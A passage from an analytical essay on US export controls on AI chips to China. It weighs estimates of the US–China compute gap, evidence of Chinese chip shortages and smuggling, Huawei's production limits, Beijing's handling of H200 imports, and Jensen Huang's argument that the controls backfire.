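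Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. Harithas's Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and Lin and Heim put the H20's computing performance at less than a sixth of the H100's, so a ratio of three in chips means a larger ratio in compute. His count also leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and counting them would reduce the ratio. Broad official measures can include slow or idle machines of little use for training large models. RAND's range of six to ten is the most plausible of these estimates for usable compute, but it is still rough.

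Harithas thinks the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, not national totals. He judged that China could match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times larger. He expected it to fall behind once a single model needed millions of chips, which he thought would happen by 2030.

The measured lag supports his point about concentration. If ideas arrive four months late, the average lag of seven months implies a compute ratio of about three, well below RAND's figure of ten. Chinese companies may be closing part of the gap by concentrating their chips on a few models. Distillation would also lower the implied ratio.

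### Signs of a shortage

Chinese executives have described chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to CSIS, he also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. He said this before R1 made his company part of the American debate, and he had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective.

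DeepSeek has also had difficulty deploying its models. After releasing R1, it suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a lack of chips is a far more likely cause. CFR similarly argued in 2026 that V4's low price mattered little while DeepSeek lacked the compute to serve many customers.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips prompted more specific warnings. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

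Lau's other remarks were less gloomy. He said that Tencent's computing was becoming more efficient every year and that Chinese suppliers would gradually take on more of the work of running models (TMTPost, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026). Tencent also expected no immediate effect on running its models or on cloud revenue, according to the Chinese technology writer 卫夕指北 (*小微日活3000万*, 2026).

That fits poorly with RAND's factory comparison, which implies that deployment should suffer before flagship training runs do. A likely explanation is that Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them, so companies depend more on foreign chips for training.

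The formula suggests a modest effect for China as a whole. If Chinese companies lost 30% of their compute once and then resumed normal growth, the lag would lengthen by less than two months. Some companies would lose much more, which is why Moonshot expects delays, according to The Business Times. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent compute from their larger Chinese rivals.

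These are all forecasts, most of them made within ten days of the rule's announcement, and BIS may still grant licences. The warnings show that Chinese companies valued the foreign chips, but they don't yet show how much worse the companies' models will be without them.

### Rented and smuggled chips

The companies that built the Chinese models had many American chips, though critics of the controls often treat those models as evidence of what good algorithms can do without such chips. DeepSeek's parent bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, relied on anonymous sources to estimate that DeepSeek also had 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China.

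Renting is better documented. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Stopping that growth would do more for the American lead than cutting off existing capacity.

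SemiAnalysis now believes smuggling has been very large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them.

Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so servers that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia appear only in China's figures. The servers arriving by these routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026.

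The price is good evidence that AI servers are reaching China through other countries. The total is less certain, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. SemiAnalysis also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check.

*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop Kimi K3, one of the newest models. If the allegations are true, K3's results are evidence of leaky controls as well as good engineering. Chinese success therefore cannot show what algorithms achieve without restricted chips. It also cannot show what well-enforced controls would achieve, because the United States has not had them.

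### Whether the gap has widened

CNAS predicted in July 2025 that the capability gap "should widen" if technical trends held and controls increasingly hindered China. So far, the gap has stayed at eight or nine points on Epoch AI's index.

RAND's forecast erred in the other direction. It expected China to match American models during 2025, which did not happen.

The formula can account for both misses. If the compute ratio stays constant, the gap in points also stays constant, but the lag in months shrinks as both sides progress faster.

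CNAS's forecast also depended on controls becoming more effective, but Washington mostly loosened them until November 2026. So although the forecast was wrong, its reasoning has not been fairly tested. The rule on rented chips could test it. If the rule sharply slows the growth of Chinese compute and the gap is still about eight points at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that compute decides the race.

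## The case that controls backfire, and the replies

Some critics argue that withholding chips has made China stronger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the best-known version of this argument at the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, a week after Washington announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. He called export control "a failure" and said it had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development", as Vaid reported in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (2025). He also said President Trump realised that the earlier rules had "exactly the wrong goal".

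Huang also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% at the start of Joe Biden's presidency to 50%. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the new licence requirement for the H20 had also contributed to a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock.

Huang argues that the controls do not slow Chinese AI because Chinese researchers find ways around the limits, that the controls speed up China's own chip industry, and that American companies lose sales in China along with the developers who build on their chips. Only the first claim depends on algorithms. The other two could be true even if no training method ever spread beyond the laboratory that invented it. Nvidia makes money from selling chips, which is a good reason to check Huang's figures but doesn't make his arguments wrong.

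### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient

People who don't sell chips have also made the argument about researchers. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, appeared nine days after R1's release. It argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" because developers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to find methods that needed fewer. It also warned that China would eventually make its own leading chips and then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation.

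Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a more cautious case. The London think tank accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute. But it argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, and that small, cheap models may matter more as AI spreads through the economy. This argument holds even if scarcity did not cause the improvements, as long as they are large enough to make up for the missing chips. Chatham House considers chip controls insufficient and wants to add other restrictions, such as checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, but it does not show that chip controls help China.

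In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen gives three replies to Zhang. Every leading laboratory, American or Chinese, was already looking for efficiency because it saves money. DeepSeek's gains continued an existing trend. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also worked hard on computing efficiency before the controls began.

The incentive therefore existed without the controls, but they may still have strengthened it. Allen accepts that the controls steered DeepSeek towards methods suited to the H800. High-Flyer's earlier work is also weak evidence, because much of it aimed to speed up trades, which is a different problem from training a model on fewer chips.

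Allen also argues that Zhang should have compared China's progress with how far it would have got without controls. He says that before 2022, leading Chinese companies produced more AI patents than their American rivals and nearly as many highly cited papers, and spent nearly as much on data centres. He thinks China might have been ahead by 2025 if it had been free to buy chips.

This reply shows that success under a constraint is not evidence that the constraint helped. Allen's guess about where China would be without controls is much less certain, because nobody can observe that world. According to McGuire's CFR analysis, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones by late 2025. He blames China's lack of chips for most of the difference, but American companies might have pulled ahead anyway during the boom that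 followed ChatGPT.

Scarcity could have made Chinese researchers more inventive and still left Chinese AI worse off. Suppose the controls cut a Chinese laboratory's training compute to a third. Its methods would have to be three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, just to match the models it would have built without the controls. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves threefold each year, so the laboratory would need a full year of extra progress. None of these critics offers evidence of a gain large enough to make up for the lost compute.

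Allen also replies that a chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another buyer, most likely an American company. Since 2022, Nvidia has been able to sell everything that TSMC could make for it. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take more of their money.

That affects what the controls cost and achieve, but not whether scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. If sales to China come out of American supply, each one narrows the compute ratio by adding to China's compute and reducing America's. But this reply depends on the shortage continuing, and it is stronger for factory capacity than for finished chips. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge suggests that it could not easily sell elsewhere the H20s it had already built for China.

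### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Huang argues that companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and that their money will pay for better Huawei chips. He was still making this argument in December 2026, when he said that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

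Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about the controls, according to CSIS. He said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028.

Estimates of Huawei's output are much less encouraging for China. McGuire gives a central and a high case for 2026. In Senate testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited another estimate, from the Institute for Progress (Feith, *AI and the American Dream*, 2026). That estimate converts all chips into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a recent and much more powerful model.

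| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Output for comparison | Huawei's computing power as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 1 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | about 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | 4% |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents | United States, 6.89 million B300 equivalents | 1% to 2% |

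Supporters of the controls published all of these figures, but the high case is generous to Huawei because it starts from twice the highest public estimate for 2025. The estimates leave out other Chinese chip designers, but if those companies together matched Huawei's high case, the Chinese total would be only 8% of Nvidia's.

RAND estimates that America has six to ten times China's total compute, a much smaller gap than these production figures imply. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled.

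Two shortages hold Huawei back. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it still uses a "7-nanometre" process, the generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Washington restricted this memory in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into a chip) made in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of the memory shortage.

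Even that output overstates what China can make for itself, because TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and McGuire says some or all of Huawei's recent chips may contain them. Huawei's plans also suggest trouble, since the chips it scheduled for 2026 have less processing power than its previous best, and it did not expect to beat the H200 until the end of 2027.

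Chinese chipmaking might be even weaker if Nvidia could sell freely, so China's low output does not settle whether Huang is right. US controls on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can supply.

Manufacturing capacity, rather than demand, currently limits Chinese chip production. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. More demand does little to raise output when a manufacturer already cannot fill its orders. High prices and guaranteed customers could still pay for new factories, so Huang may be right over the next ten years even if he is wrong about the next few.

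### Why China wants its own chips

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set targets for one in its 2015 plan, "Made in China 2025". In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Allen adds that Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in mid-2019, before Nvidia had one. Huawei could not meet demand for its chips after the first Trump administration cut it off from TSMC in 2020. China also came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars, though America applied no export controls to either. Tesla helped to train the Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors.

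Some of Allen's evidence supports Huang's argument. In April 2018 Washington restricted exports to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project. YMTC faced no significant controls at the time but feared they would come.

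Allen concludes that controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, which is different from helping China achieve it faster. That seems right, and the YMTC case also weakens the argument for Huang's proposed remedy. If fear of future controls can drive Chinese companies away from American suppliers, lifting today's controls will not bring them all back.

### Beijing's response to the H200

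The H200 provided a test, because Washington began allowing sales and Beijing held them back. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

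The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. Beijing licensed imports case by case and required most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to an earlier report, Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and only for training, because officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

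Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. One source said sellers in the unofficial market were asking over six million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

The stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $15,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $9 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200's generation of chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, it may not yet count the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. In the same announcement, on 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

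If the figure is right, Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip performs about 60% as well as an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H200. By that measure, 600,000 H200s equal about a million Huawei chips, which is the company's entire output for 2026 in McGuire's central case.

McGuire called Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Washington has approved a better chip and Beijing has still let in very few. But Feith thinks some officials may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

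Whatever the motive, Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's case for selling. Washington cannot make China accept the sales it permits, and Beijing is already protecting the market for Huawei. Chinese officials also have good reason not to depend on Nvidia, because American policy on the H20 changed twice in four months.

### Lost sales and lost developers

Huang is concerned about developers because software written for one maker's chips takes time to move to another's, and a chip becomes more useful to everyone as more people write software for it. Huang says half the world's AI researchers are in China and that "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own". Their work would then improve Huawei's software, and Chinese models that run best on Huawei's chips could help sell those chips abroad. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country",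 according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

So far Nvidia has lost less than its falling market share suggests. The Hutong Research analyst whom Kok and colleagues cite puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% in 2025, slightly above Huang's figure. A smaller share of a growing market can also still mean rising sales. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission. Their combined list price is over $35 billion.

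Chinese developers have also kept writing software for the Nvidia chips they rent abroad. The November 2026 rule on rented chips may change that, so Huang's warning about developers is more plausible now than when he first gave it.

Lost revenue could also reduce what Nvidia spends on research. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of its revenue. But as long as Nvidia can sell its output elsewhere, the controls mainly change who buys its chips. Allen adds that by Huang's logic America should sell nuclear submarines to China, since the sales would fund American research and discourage Chinese shipyards. The comparison shows that revenue alone cannot justify a sale, but it doesn't address Huang's point about developers, because submarines don't support a software industry as chips do.

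Chinese chips are not yet a serious competitor abroad, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. In late 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI data centre outside China owned and operated by a Chinese company. The 35,000 advanced chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates that year had half the processing power of Huawei's annual output.

Large sales to China would have a more immediate drawback. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If four companies shared the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The chips would make up about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces that year.

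If the million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies were due to have abroad at the end of 2026 are 30% of their compute, their total is about 3.3 million. Three million H200s would nearly double that. By the formula in the previous section, this would shorten the capability lag by about three months, a large part of a seven-month lead. At Beijing's reported limit of 200,000 chips, the lag would shorten by about a week.

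Feith argues that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of American success, because chips sold to China help Chinese companies compete with American models and cloud services outside China. Huang replies, in effect, that they will compete anyway and should do so on American hardware. Feith's argument is stronger on current evidence, because Huawei cannot yet supply the hardware those companies would need and Nvidia could.

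Huang's position in Washington has weakened. He resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November under pressure from President Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), and many members of Congress from both parties called for tighter controls. Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls, and a consultant told Kok and colleagues that the company would now want to avoid looking too close to China.

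On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He still argued that America is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts the main premise of the controls, that having more and better chips is an advantage, but disputes how many chips China can have before that advantage is at risk.
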